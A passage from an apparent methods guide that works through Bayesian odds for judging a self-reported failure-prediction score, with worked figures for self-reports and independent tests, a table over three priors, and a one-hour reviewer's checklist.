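Let the claim be that the invented author's score has an AUC of at least 0.80 on new runs of his own system. Suppose the reviewer's prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of authors with a sound score would report figures this good, but so would 50% of authors whose score is unsound, because of leakage, circular labels or repeated attempts. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8:

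odds after the self-report = 1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2, a probability of about 17%

Next, an outside team tests the frozen score on new runs. If a sound score would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16:

odds after the test = 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, a probability of about 76%

If the score fails instead, the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability drops to 4%. The next table repeats the calculation for two other priors.

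| Prior | After the self-report | After a passed test | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 17% | 76% | 4% |
| 30% | 44% | 93% | 14% |

A passed test can outweigh a difference in reputation. A reviewer might give a well-known laboratory's score a prior of 30% and an unknown author's 5%. The unknown author's score would rise to 60% after a passed test, while the laboratory's would reach only 44% if it were just self-reported.

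The ratios also depend on how often an unsound framework would produce the same evidence. If the author tried so many formulas that an unsound one would yield such figures 90% of the time, the self-report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If a language model wrote up the analysis and the reviewer thinks an unsound framework would report such figures 75% of the time, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to about 12%.

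Passing an easy outside test is also weak evidence. If an unsound score would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%, a sound score is only four times as likely to pass as an unsound one, and a pass after the self-report raises the probability that the score is sound to only 44%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence don't share a flaw. Suppose the outside team labels failures with the author's rule, and that rule uses the same error counts as the score. An unsound score would then pass for the same reason it first looked good. The second ratio would be close to 1, so the reviewer's estimate should stay near 17%. Similarly, a hundred successful reruns of the author's code on his data would provide hardly more evidence than one.

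### A review in one hour

A reviewer with one hour could ask these questions in order, stopping to write to the author if a missing answer makes the remaining questions pointless.

1. What exactly is the claim? It could be a fit to old logs, prediction of new cases, transfer to other systems, or less harm. Judge the evidence against that claim alone. (5 minutes)
2. Has anyone outside the project tested the frozen score on new data? If so, spend most of the remaining time on that test. (5 minutes)
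3. Who labelled the failures, by what rule, and does the score use any of the same measurements? The invented author's write-up has no answer, so his review would pause here. (10 minutes)
4. How many independent failures are there? Count runs or incidents, not sessions. (5 minutes)
5. Did the author keep whole runs, and later periods, out of everything used to build and tune the score? (10 minutes)
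6. How well does a simple baseline do on the same cases, such as the number of error messages? (5 minutes)
7. Are the figures plausible together? Compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate, and the ECE with the base rate itself. (5 minutes)
8. Do the released scores and labels give the reported AUC, and do a few rows match the raw logs? If there is no file, ask for one. (10 minutes)
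9. How many formulas, thresholds and labelling rules did the author try, and does a dated plan show which came first? If the author doesn't say, assume there were several. (5 minutes)
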